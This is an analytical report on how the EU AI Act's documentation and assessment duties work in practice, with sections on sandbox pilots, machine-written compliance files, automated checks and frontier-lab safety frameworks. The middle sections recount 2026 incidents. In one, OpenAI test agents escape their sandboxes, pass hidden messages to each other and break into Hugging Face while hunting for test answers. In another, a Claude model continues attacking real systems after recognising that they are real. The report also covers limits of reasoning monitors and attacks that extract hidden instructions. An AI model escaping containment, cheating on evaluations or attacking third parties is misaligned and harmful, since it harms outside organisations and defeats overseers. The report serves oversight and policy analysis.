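Critics of self-assessment can base much of their case on the text of the Act. Under Article 43, most Annex III systems go through internal control, which Annex VI describes as an examination of documents and processes. The provider decides which risks are acceptable and which thresholds to use under Article 9, and what accuracy is appropriate under Article 15. Under Article 6, it can also decide that the high-risk rules do not apply to its system. Norda could meet each deadline with a tidy file and an easy test, and no outsider would have to read the file before employers started using the system to reject people.

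Defenders of the Act can reply that it requires tests as well as documents. Article 9 requires testing before release, and Annex IV requires the signed results. Article 74 gives authorities access to the data, and they can test the program themselves. They can also reopen a provider's claim that its system is not high-risk. Misleading an authority is punishable in itself, and breaches of the provider's duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small companies the lower figure is the limit, so if Norda has a turnover of €6 million, its maximum fine is €180,000.

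The defenders are right about what the law demands, but their argument depends on authorities using their powers. Suppose an authority examines a random 20 of 1,000 self-assessed systems each year. The chance that it checks Norda is 2% in any year and about 8% over four years, the maximum validity of a notified body's certificate for an Annex III system. Complaints and incident reports would improve those odds when failures are visible, but not when qualified applicants go unnoticed. The delay in setting up national authorities is therefore a bigger problem for Norda's applicants than the wording of Annex VI.

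Sending every system to a notified body would guarantee an outside review, but not a good one, as the PIP case showed, and there may be too few competent assessors. Article 43 allows the Commission to extend the notified-body procedure to the rest of Annex III, after considering how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity. To judge how well internal control works, the Commission would need to know how often self-assessed systems fail independent tests. Authorities could measure this by testing a random sample and publishing the results.

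## Early preparation for the EU AI Act: what studies have found

Nobody can yet study how providers behave under the AI Act's high-risk duties, because the first of those duties begin only in December 2027. *MARLA* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how regulators can learn from early assessments, states that the evidence from formal assessments "does not yet exist in mature form". Researchers have instead run trials, followed one company's voluntary preparation, interviewed AI staff, and experimented with invented files and automatic checks. This work can show what a method finds and how developers respond to a rule, but not what a provider does when a bad result could lead to a lost sale or a fine.

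### Trials on two working chatbots

Banque Internationale à Luxembourg let researchers test its customer chatbot for bias. The researchers started with seven personal characteristics to compare, such as country of origin, and expanded the list to eleven with the bank's customer service staff. The staff then drafted more than a hundred test questions in English, French and German, which the researchers used for thousands of test runs.

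The chatbot gave no openly discriminatory answers, which the researchers attributed to its guardrails, the filters that block inappropriate requests. But the filters rejected some questions involving one community while allowing equivalent questions involving another. Someone reading a file that listed the guardrails as a safety measure would have had no reason to suspect this inconsistency. The bank decided to adjust the chatbot so that it refused fewer legitimate questions. Buscemi and colleagues do not report how often the filters made mistakes or how the chatbot performed after the change.

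Covenance, an Italian start-up, took part in a rehearsal for the Act's regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company tests a system under an authority's supervision before selling it. The authority then writes an exit report on the tests, results and lessons. Each EU country must have at least one sandbox by 2 August 2027, a year later than first planned. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that an exit report gives no presumption of conformity, although notified bodies and market surveillance authorities must take it "positively into account".

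Covenance's product itself produces compliance documents. An AI agent questions the user from a checklist and then writes the risk report for a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Lawyers from EUSAiR, the EU project that organised the pilot, played the role of the authority, and a Luxembourg research institute tested the system. Although the system was not high-risk, Covenance asked for accuracy and robustness tests.

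The testers tried to manipulate the agent, including by trying to avoid giving complete answers to the checklist, and found it vulnerable. They also found that its performance differed so much between English, Italian and French that testing only one language would have been misleading. Covenance added guardrails and committed to testing every language it intends to support. It also stopped assuming that it could soon replace its American language model with a European one.

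The pilot had two weaknesses that could recur in real sandboxes. No data protection expert took part in the testing, so the testers had to decide for themselves what a correct answer was. Covenance also had to pay for every query to the model, which limited the number of tests. By the rule of thumb described for the Nimrod, 300 attacks without a success rule out only success rates above about 1%. Ruling out rates above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attacks, which a small company may not be able to afford.

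Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator*, describe the software behind the same pilot. They warn that a provider that helps choose the tests has a conflict of interest, because it can make its system look good "through omission rather than misreporting". Their software therefore lists the chosen tests in the report, and the authority can require a minimum set. The list is useful only to a reader who knows which tests to expect. For example, a report on Covenance could have been fully accurate even if it covered only English.

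### One company prepares before it has to

Both of those companies wanted to know how their systems behaved. *Engaged AI Governance* follows a third company, an AI start-up with about ten people in development and related roles. Its products support training and work in industry. They are not high-risk, but the managers decided to prepare for the Act in case that changed.

The company already held ISO 27001 and ISO 42001 certificates, but its AI governance consisted mainly of the knowledge of one employee, the AI governance officer, and documents that colleagues rarely used. The officer was also the study's first author. This gave the researchers unusually good access, but it meant that staff gave their opinions to a colleague with a stake in the project.

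The officer condensed the relevant parts of the Act into 14 requirements. In November 2025, eight staff, seven of them engineers or developers, spent 90 minutes on them. They noted what the company already did about each requirement, proposed further steps, and agreed where to place each proposal on a chart of impact against effort. An outside facilitator kept separate notes. The researchers followed three tasks over the next eight weeks.

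| Requirement | What the company did | Working time | Effect on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Installed software that records each step the AI takes | About 32 hours | Developers can trace errors |
| Telling users that they are dealing with AI | Checked the existing notices and recorded the result | About 2 hours | None |
| Technical documentation | Drew diagrams of how the software fits together | About 8 hours | None |

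Logging brought the only clear change. Developers used to depend on customers' descriptions of an error, which were often incomplete, and can now see what happened. The Act may explain little of this change, however, because the team had already planned to install the software for debugging. The logs also do not meet the Act's requirements for certain high-risk systems, because they identify the customer's organisation but not the person who checked a result.

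For several other requirements, the company mostly needed to write down what it was already doing. Its designers had built human review into the product so that users would feel they were working with the AI, and it maintained its security measures for business reasons. Such records take little work to produce and may be accurate, but producing them does not make anyone safer.

The developers rated the value of technical documentation beyond compliance as "negligible" for practical reasons. They thought it might help new colleagues or customers, but not enough to justify the effort, and they expected keeping it current to be a burden. The Commission's simplified form for small companies was also not yet available, so a detailed file might later have needed rewriting. They saw no more value in formal risk management, because they already looked for risks when they tested and reviewed code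 and thought the Act's more formal process would mainly serve auditors.

Their rating measures the benefit to people who already know the software. An inspector who has never seen the software would gain much more from the same diagrams, so the rating does not show that the file is useless. But developers have a better reason to maintain records they use themselves, such as the logs.

After the workshop, one participant saw governance "less like a necessary evil". Seven of the eight participants still agreed that governance competed with product quality for time and resources. The study covered one small company that volunteered, so neither finding can be generalised, and eight weeks is too short to tell whether the change in attitude lasts.

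### When documents reach the people who decide

Deng and colleagues take a much broader view, reviewing 161 studies of work on responsible AI in companies. Of these, 106 used interviews, 28 used surveys and 26 used workshops, and some used more than one method. The studies date from 2019 to August 2025. Only nine included participants from Asia, and most of the studies concerned older predictive systems rather than generative AI.

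Companies now document more than they used to. Studies published up to 2022 often found no records of how a team had considered fairness or other risks, which left colleagues unable to explain a model's results later. More recent studies describe internal databases of failures reported by users, and staff whose performance targets include good documentation. But teams still follow inconsistent standards, do not always know who is responsible for a document, and struggle to update documents as models change.

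Practitioners also lack time and knowledge. More than 120 of the studies mention that companies give responsible AI lower priority than other development work. In a 2023 study included in the review, Balayn and colleagues found that some practitioners ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. A team that does this can document a good result even if its model fails most of the measures.

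Deng and colleagues' warning about symbolic compliance follows from this, because companies are adding committees and review procedures without always giving them influence over what they release. Review boards, for example, are still rare and often lack clear authority or resources. The review suggests several conditions under which written assessments are more likely to influence a product:

- Developers assess risks during their ordinary product reviews, early enough to change the design.
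- A named person is responsible for the result, has the staff and time to do the work, and can take a concern to someone with the power to act on it.
- The document explains the trade-offs and records what the team did about each risk.
- Staff know how to use the methods, and the methods suit the particular product.

An assessment might find that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to teenagers. A manager may never read that finding if it is filed after the launch, but someone with authority has to deal with it if the company cannot launch until a manager has signed for the repair. The conditions Deng and colleagues recommend are sensible and based mainly on what practitioners told researchers, but the review does not measure how much any condition changes a product.

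### Documentation for systems that do not exist

Developers who see little value in documentation can now ask a language model to write it. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) did so for a different reason in *AIReg-Bench*, which tests whether language models can judge compliance with the AI Act. The test needed sample technical documentation, but real files are rarely public, so they had GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, make some up.

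1. The model invented high-risk AI systems for eight uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the supervision of exams.
2. It took one of five articles of the Act at a time and wrote a profile of how the system complied with it or broke it. The violations had to be realistic and subtle.
3. It wrote an excerpt of technical documentation to match the profile, without stating whether the system complied. The instructions allowed it to "fictionalise evidence, research, findings, and details", and told it to keep the invented numbers consistent.

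This produced 120 excerpts, a third of them steered towards compliance. Six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers then scored the excerpts, with three people assigned to each. They gave one score from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply, and another for how plausible the excerpt was as a real company's documentation.

The experts generally found the excerpts convincing. Of their 360 plausibility scores, 276 (77%) were 4 or 5, and only 34 were 1 or 2. These scores may be somewhat too high, because some of the experts had earlier helped improve the instructions given to the model.

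The experts found compliance harder to agree on. Their agreement was 0.651 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Marino and colleagues consider this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. One excerpt about risk management in credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. Two companies with identical files could therefore get opposite answers from different assessors, at least until standards and court rulings clarify the Act's requirements.

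Ten language models then scored the same excerpts. Marino and colleagues compared each model with the experts' median score, using a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements most:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the scores ÷ average squared difference expected by chance).

| Model | Weighted kappa | Same score as the experts | Higher score | Lower score |
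|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 58% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 53% | 43% | 5% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 44% | 54% | 2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores were within one point of the experts' on all but seven excerpts. The weaker models were mostly too lenient, which is the more dangerous error for an authority that uses a model to decide which files to examine more closely. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors are probably better at both judging and writing such files.

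Even perfect agreement between models and lawyers would show only that they read a text the same way. The excerpts didn't describe real systems, so nobody could check whether the reported tests had taken place. The instructions also ruled out violations that consisted of lies or missing details in the documentation, so the experts could rely on the invented provider's candid description to spot an unlawful system.

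A dishonest provider would instead ask a language model for a clean file. PIP's staff had to keep false records consistent for years, whereas a model can produce a consistent set of false test results in minutes, so consistency is now much weaker evidence of honesty. In the earlier illustration, a buyer already learned little from a clean file. If every provider can generate one, unsafe systems will have clean files as often as safe ones, and readers won't be able to use the files to tell which systems are unsafe.

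Automated assessment could widen the gap between documented compliance and actual safety. Marino and colleagues warn that developers might manipulate their documentation to get a good result from the model assessing it. A provider with access to the authority's model could keep rewriting its documentation until it got the top score, without changing the AI system.

There is nothing wrong with using a language model to write up real test results. But an authority has to be able to tell such a file from one written without real tests, so it needs evidence that the file's writer cannot simply generate. It could repeat a sample of the tests on the version customers are using, or obtain the system's logs directly.

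### Turning a legal duty into an automatic test

In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) collect evidence from the running AI system and from the files and data developers use to build it. They translate the Act's requirements into 43 automated checks. Some run while developers prepare a new version, others can block its release, and the rest monitor it in use. Each check records its result and the relevant article of the Act.

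The difficult step is choosing the numbers. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of robustness. Paul and Nandy turn this into a minimum pass rate for a set of attacks:

required pass rate = the higher of (a) the minimum for the field and (b) the rate the provider claimed − the drop it tolerates.

The minimum comes from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once one exists. Suppose Norda, the hiring software company, claims in its technical documentation that its program resists 96% of attempts to manipulate it with hidden text in a CV. Norda allows a drop of three percentage points, and the minimum for the field is 90%. The required rate is then 93%, so a new version that resists 92% of attempts fails.

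If Norda had claimed only 92% at the start, the required rate would be 90%, and the same version would pass. The formula makes it easier for cautious or unambitious providers to pass, so keeping out weak systems depends mainly on the minimum for the field. Until a standard sets that minimum, the provider also chooses the benchmark it comes from. Paul and Nandy's software records all three numbers and their sources so that an assessor can challenge them.

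The software tests for bias in a similar way, sending the chatbot the same request many times and changing only details such as the user's age, income or nationality. It then compares eight features of the replies, including how strongly the chatbot recommends something and how much it stresses the risks. The chatbot fails if any feature differs between groups by more than chance would explain.

### Comparison with an expert audit

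Paul and Nandy tried the method on two company systems that lawyers and engineers had audited by hand. One was a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day, and the other wrote 3,500 marketing texts a day. The experts had found eight problems in the chatbot and four in the text generator. The automatic checks found all twelve, none of which appeared in the companies' existing documentation. The expert audit of the chatbot took 72 hours. The new method took 18 hours, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures the software reported.

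One problem with the chatbot shows why systems are worth checking while they are running. The chatbot based its answers on a collection of 84,000 documents, which staff regularly rebuilt. Over three rebuilds in six weeks, the share of answers containing invented information rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. Nobody had changed the model, so the company had not reassessed the system or updated its fact sheet. An automatic comparison of the document collections would have triggered an alert at the first rebuild.

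The comparison with the experts is encouraging but limited. Paul and Nandy tested their own tool on only two systems and do not report how many false alarms it raised. The tool found all twelve known problems, but a tool that misses about one in five would still do so about 7% of the time (0.8 to the power of 12). Nobody knows which problems both the experts and the software missed.

### What a passing number leaves out

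When a release depends on a number, developers will work to improve it. The marketing system's safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful texts but let through 34% of texts that were technically true but written to mislead. If the company had set a threshold only for openly harmful texts, the system would have passed easily, and its developers would have had little reason to examine the misleading ones.

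The precise wording of a threshold can also matter. The chatbot's staff reviewed 50 of its 12,000 daily answers, and the software rated that share as far too small to detect a 5% fall in quality. Whether 50 is enough depends on what the company wants to know. If 5% of answers are bad, a random 50 have a 92% chance of including at least one, but estimating the share of bad answers to within five percentage points can take up to 385 answers. A rule that required only "adequate sampling" would not specify which of these goals the sample must meet. A fixed percentage would be the wrong requirement, because the number of answers reviewed matters more than their share of the total.

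Developers can also tune a system to pass a particular test without making it much safer. In a set of 200 attacks, 23% got the chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions, and 8% got it to give advice it should have refused. Engineers could reach a perfect score by blocking each successful attack individually, but slightly different attacks would still work as well as before. An outside tester who keeps some of the attacks secret and replaces them regularly would make this much harder.

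Paul and Nandy acknowledge that a passing result covers only the checks someone has written, and that their eight features will miss other kinds of bias. A fixed list could also have missed the uneven filters in the Luxembourg bank's chatbot, which the researchers found with a test configuration they had designed for a different purpose. They recommended testing for that problem separately only after they had found it.

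## Safety frameworks and outside assessors for general-purpose AI models

Norda, the hiring company in the earlier example, built its program on another company's language model. The AI Act calls such models general-purpose because customers can use them for many tasks. It regulates their developers separately from the providers of high-risk systems. Article 55 adds duties for developers of the most capable models, which may pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a large scale. These developers must assess and reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

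### Three documents and their readers

The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how developers can meet these duties. Companies that sign the part on systemic risk write a safety framework for the company and a report on each model that may pose such a risk. Developers also usually publish a system card when they release a model, as they did before the Code existed.

| Document | What the developer writes in it | Who reads it | When it changes, using OpenAI as the example |
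|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The risks it watches for, the thresholds, what it will do at each one, and who is responsible | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Review at least every 12 months |
| Model report | The results of its risk assessment for one model, the safeguards, and why it accepts the remaining risk | The AI Office | After a serious incident or an important change; otherwise a decision every six months on whether the most capable models need an update |
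| System card | Selected test results and safeguards for one model | Anyone | At launch, with occasional additions |

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, based its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) mainly on the Code. Besides the risks and thresholds, the draft has sections on who is responsible for each risk, whether those people have enough resources, and how the company promotes a healthy attitude to risk. METR warned that it did not consider the example state of the art.

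OpenAI published a safety framework called the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026. It covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. Each risk except manipulation has three tiers. For cyberattacks, a model in the lowest tier gives about as much help as public sources. A model in the highest tier can, for example, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

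OpenAI tests a model before deployment to see whether it has reached a new tier. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI adds safeguards or does not deploy the model. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would make that reasoning fail. A regulator can use those conditions to check whether the reasoning still holds. But the developer chooses the thresholds and decides whether it has met them, as Norda does under internal control.

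OpenAI publishes only a summary of the framework it maintains under the Code, so the public sees less than officials do. Few officials are available to read the full version. Shortly before the European Commission's AI Office gained its powers, 40 of its 140 staff were working on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

### OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face

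In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is OpenAI's account of what happened. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. It ran them in isolated virtual computers and intended the agents to work separately, without internet access. The agents got out, and left one another messages in an internal service that many of them could reach. A research model that OpenAI never planned to release was behind most of this activity.

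| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | During training, an agent reaches the internet from a closed environment; an internal team notices such access in late May |
| 28 May | OpenAI publishes its framework |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and staff decide that the tests can continue |
| 4 to 8 July | Agents overload the internal service; OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing; agents regain internet access |
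| 9 July | OpenAI publishes the system card for its new GPT-5.6 models |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the break-in |

The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* adds details from the technical report. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Inside OpenAI, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert.

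The agents were looking for answers to their test. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages. Most agents already had an answer that OpenAI's grading software would have accepted. They kept looking because they had read online that the test also checked how they found the answer, which OpenAI's version did not do. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded agents for this kind of cheating.

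### What OpenAI's documents had told readers

OpenAI wrote in the framework that "model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress [outgoing connections] by default". This accurately described the design, and OpenAI had tested the sandbox. But the sandboxes could reach an internal service that had internet access, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in that service. This is a case of means-ends decoupling, in which an organization carries out a policy but the policy doesn't achieve its purpose.

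A careful reader of the framework might have noticed that OpenAI applies its risk assessment to models it has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to internal ones. The main model in the incident was internal, so much of the framework may never have applied to it.

OpenAI also wrote that its environments were "continuously monitored". It had security alerts, one of which eventually exposed the agents. However, the monitors that read an agent's written reasoning for signs of misconduct did not run on these tests, although OpenAI used them on many training runs and on most of its internal coding agents. An outsider could have found this gap from a list of activities and the monitors that ran on each, but not from the phrase "continuously monitored".

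The framework also describes a plan for staff to assess, escalate and investigate incidents. OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in its incident response. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know how significant the agents' messages were, although another team had seen some of that activity in May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. The company has since promised clearer rules on when to escalate, who must respond and who can stop a test, which suggests that the old plan left some of this unclear.

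The system card is harder to judge. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that the company's two strongest new models had been "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets" in testing. Two days later, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. The card did not cover the research model that led the attack, but agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model it did cover, repeated one of the break-ins and copied private test data into a public dataset. These agents could build on what others had found. OpenAI thinks this sharing let the group do much more than any single agent could have, so a test of one agent working alone would have underestimated the danger.

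OpenAI had given some warning in the same card. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its users' intentions more often than the previous model, and described a case in which the model used login credentials without permission. OpenAI called the rate low, but in July it was running many agents for long periods on tasks that may have been impossible, and a low rate is much less reassuring in those conditions.

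OpenAI's framework also mentions its ISO 27001 certificate and SOC 2 audits. OpenAI reports that the agents did not affect customers' data, so the incident doesn't show that the certificate or the audits were wrong.

### Would better monitoring have been enough?

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. It now requires this monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters doubts that such monitoring offers much practical protection, because recognising misconduct in one record is much easier than raising useful alerts across millions.

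If a company monitors a million agent runs a day and its monitor wrongly flags one harmless run in 10,000, its staff will receive about 100 false alarms a day. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If all 100 false alarms were in that category, checking them could take up to 50 hours of work a day.

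OpenAI made its estimate in hindsight, after improving its investigation monitors to recognise this kind of behaviour. The useful figures would be how often the monitor detects new kinds of misconduct and how many false alarms it raises. OpenAI could publish both in its system cards.

### Anthropic's tests were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of its own hacking tests. Anthropic reports in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had gained access to real systems, across three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic identified all three incidents on 24 July, and three days later it notified the two organisations it could reach, neither of which had noticed anything.

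Anthropic usually runs these tests without an internet connection and tells the model so. In the six runs, Anthropic's written instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environment. Neither company knew this. Claude therefore began by treating real computers as part of the exercise. The three models behaved differently once they saw signs that the targets were real.

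| Model | Runs | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Recognised that the system was real and continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Considered that it might be on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation; its harmful software ran on 15 outside systems |
| An internal research model | 1 | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than a training failure. This view fits the third case well but the first less well, because Opus 4.7 continued after recognising the truth, though in two of the four runs it decided the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic sees a possible improvement in its newer models but warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases.

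An auditor who sampled the records would probably have found nothing. The chance that a random sample of 1,000 runs contains none of the six is about

(1 − 1,000 ÷ 141,006)⁶ = 96%.

Anthropic found them by searching every run for a specific problem, and it did that only after another company had described one.

OpenAI had built the isolation it described in writing, but the agents got past it, while Anthropic's described isolation was missing from the start. Trying to open an outside web page before each test could have exposed Anthropic's mistake in seconds. OpenAI's sandbox would have passed that check, so OpenAI needed to let testers attack the sandbox and watch what the agents did.

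### The Commission's questions

The Commission started using its new powers in August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. In October it turned to the two sets of incidents, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) was the first to report that it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic.

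Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, as Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, recounts, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has described the topics of the Office's first requests without naming the companies:

- security, including whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of;
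- evaluation by outsiders;
- how developers monitor the use of their models.

These are good questions to ask a company whose framework describes restricted connections and continuous monitoring, because answering them adequately requires details of specific tests. A company that gives incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and demand access, including to source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains.

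Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days later, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly turnover, but the Commission has not found that either company broke the law.

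### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

Article 2(8) of the AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Küsters concludes that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the Act's reporting rules for this reason. The Next Web similarly argues that the duties in Article 55 begin when a developer places a model on the market, and that OpenAI never did so with the model that led the attack.

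The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in the same week as the break-in. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it probably does not apply to agents that escaped from one.

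An exemption is reasonable because a company may test less if it risks a fine whenever a dangerous model misbehaves in a test. But both companies switch off many of their usual safeguards for hacking tests to measure what the model can do without them. If the exemption applies in full, the law requires the least documentation when developers know the least about a model and have the fewest restraints on it.

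OpenAI has reported at least one other episode to the Commission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* concerns a disused website that OpenAI's agents took over in the spring to pass messages to one another. The Commission's spokesperson would not say when OpenAI filed the report, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the requirement to file "without undue delay". He warned that such reports "are not just a tick-box" and must be precise about what the company will do.

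In the United States, California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but the Institute for Law & AI considers it far from clear that the Hugging Face break-in triggered those laws.

### Why a result may not describe the model people use

A developer can change a model without changing its name. About a month after the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI released new versions of two of the models the card covered. The July versions stayed in use in some products, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* distinguishes the versions by month. A customer who had read only the July card, and knew only that a product ran on "GPT-5.6 Sol", could not tell whether the card's test results applied to that product.

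A model's test results also depend on the instructions and software around it. After the break-in, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the hacking test. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's users get. For example, a rate of 10% without them could fall below 0.1% with them. Both figures would be correct, but a buyer who connects the bare model to other tools could get a result closer to 10%. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested.

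A model report needs to record the model version, tools and safeguards used in each test. OpenAI's framework lists further training and new integrations as possible reasons to update a report, but OpenAI decides whether a change is important enough to warrant an update.

### Outside reviews before the summer

Outsiders had been reading some of these documents in detail for months. In early 2026, METR reviewed a section of an Anthropic report about the risk that the company's models would automate AI research. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR expected Anthropic to revise the public text as a result of the exchange, and promised another review if the revision changed METR's opinion.

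METR's review included testing as well as reading. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and METR reports that this uncovered several new weaknesses. A reviewer who had only read Anthropic's description of those systems would probably have missed them.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, so readers can tell whether a gap in the text matters. The assessment ended on 16 March, about eight weeks before OpenAI's agents left their first message, so it could not have reported that message.

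### Assessors inside the companies

Placing assessors permanently inside a company avoids that problem. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees now had access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models; Transluce, which builds tools for examining how models behave; and Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

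| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access and scope | Six people with access like that of employees | Each organisation works within a scope agreed with OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports | The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can request delays |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

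Anthropic gives its other outside evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish than it gives METR, so METR's terms are not typical of its outside testing.

An outside assessor's scope strongly affects what it finds. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that the organisation assessed deception, scheming and sabotage for the GPT-5.6 system card. An assessor could do that task very well without ever checking the network connections of a hacking test. METR's staff at Anthropic may be better placed to notice something nobody asked them about, but six people cannot follow everything a large developer does, and they would have to know that a test existed before they could ask how it was isolated.

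Redaction and delay are reasonable in moderation. An assessor that finds a security flaw should give the company time to repair it, and a public report should not help attackers. But a company can call much of its work confidential. Readers could judge a redacted report from any of the four assessors at OpenAI if it included a statement like METR's on whether the missing text affected the conclusions. A request for delay is weaker than a veto, though an assessor that hopes to keep its access has a reason to agree.

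Readers also need to know who pays the assessor, what share of its income comes from that payer, and whether payment depends on the result. They also need to know whether the assessor receives free computing time or privileged access, since an organisation whose research depends on these could lose more than a fee by publishing an unwelcome report.

### The White House deadline

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.

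Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, by 31 January 2027. A company that meets the first deadline will choose its auditor, and perhaps agree what the auditor will examine, before it knows the standards. It could then have to widen the contract in February, or the auditor could measure the company against the company's own goals, as Google's privacy assessor did.

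## Evidence that planning and audit duties can change conduct

The developers that agreed to hire auditors under the White House Accord will choose and pay those auditors themselves. Industrial plants in Gujarat, India, also chose and paid their own auditors when four economists tested an alternative there. Defenders of documentation can cite some measured results from that experiment, and from research on American laws that required plants to write plans, in response to the failures.

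### The defence of documentation

The case for paper duties depends on three premises, each of which needs its own kind of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Writing a plan makes people look for risks and deal with some of them | Less harm at organisations with the duty than at similar ones without it |
| Signing a statement makes people careful, because they are liable if it is false | Fewer false statements where punishment is a real prospect than where it is not |
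| A record lets other people investigate later | Cases in which an investigator used the record to find something that would otherwise have stayed hidden |

Earlier cases support the premise that records let outsiders check audits. French judges used PIP's purchasing records to work out what the auditors should have noticed, and researchers could recalculate New York's bias audits because employers had to publish them. But records help only when someone uses them, and the courts used PIP's only after thousands of women had received the implants.

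Coglianese and Nash argue in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that a law requiring planning can change what a company does even when reducing a risk would already be profitable. Looking for such opportunities takes time and money, and managers may not expect enough benefit to start. If a law makes them look, they will tend to act on whatever helps both the environment and the company's profits. A plan can also inform neighbours, customers or officials, who then put pressure on the company.

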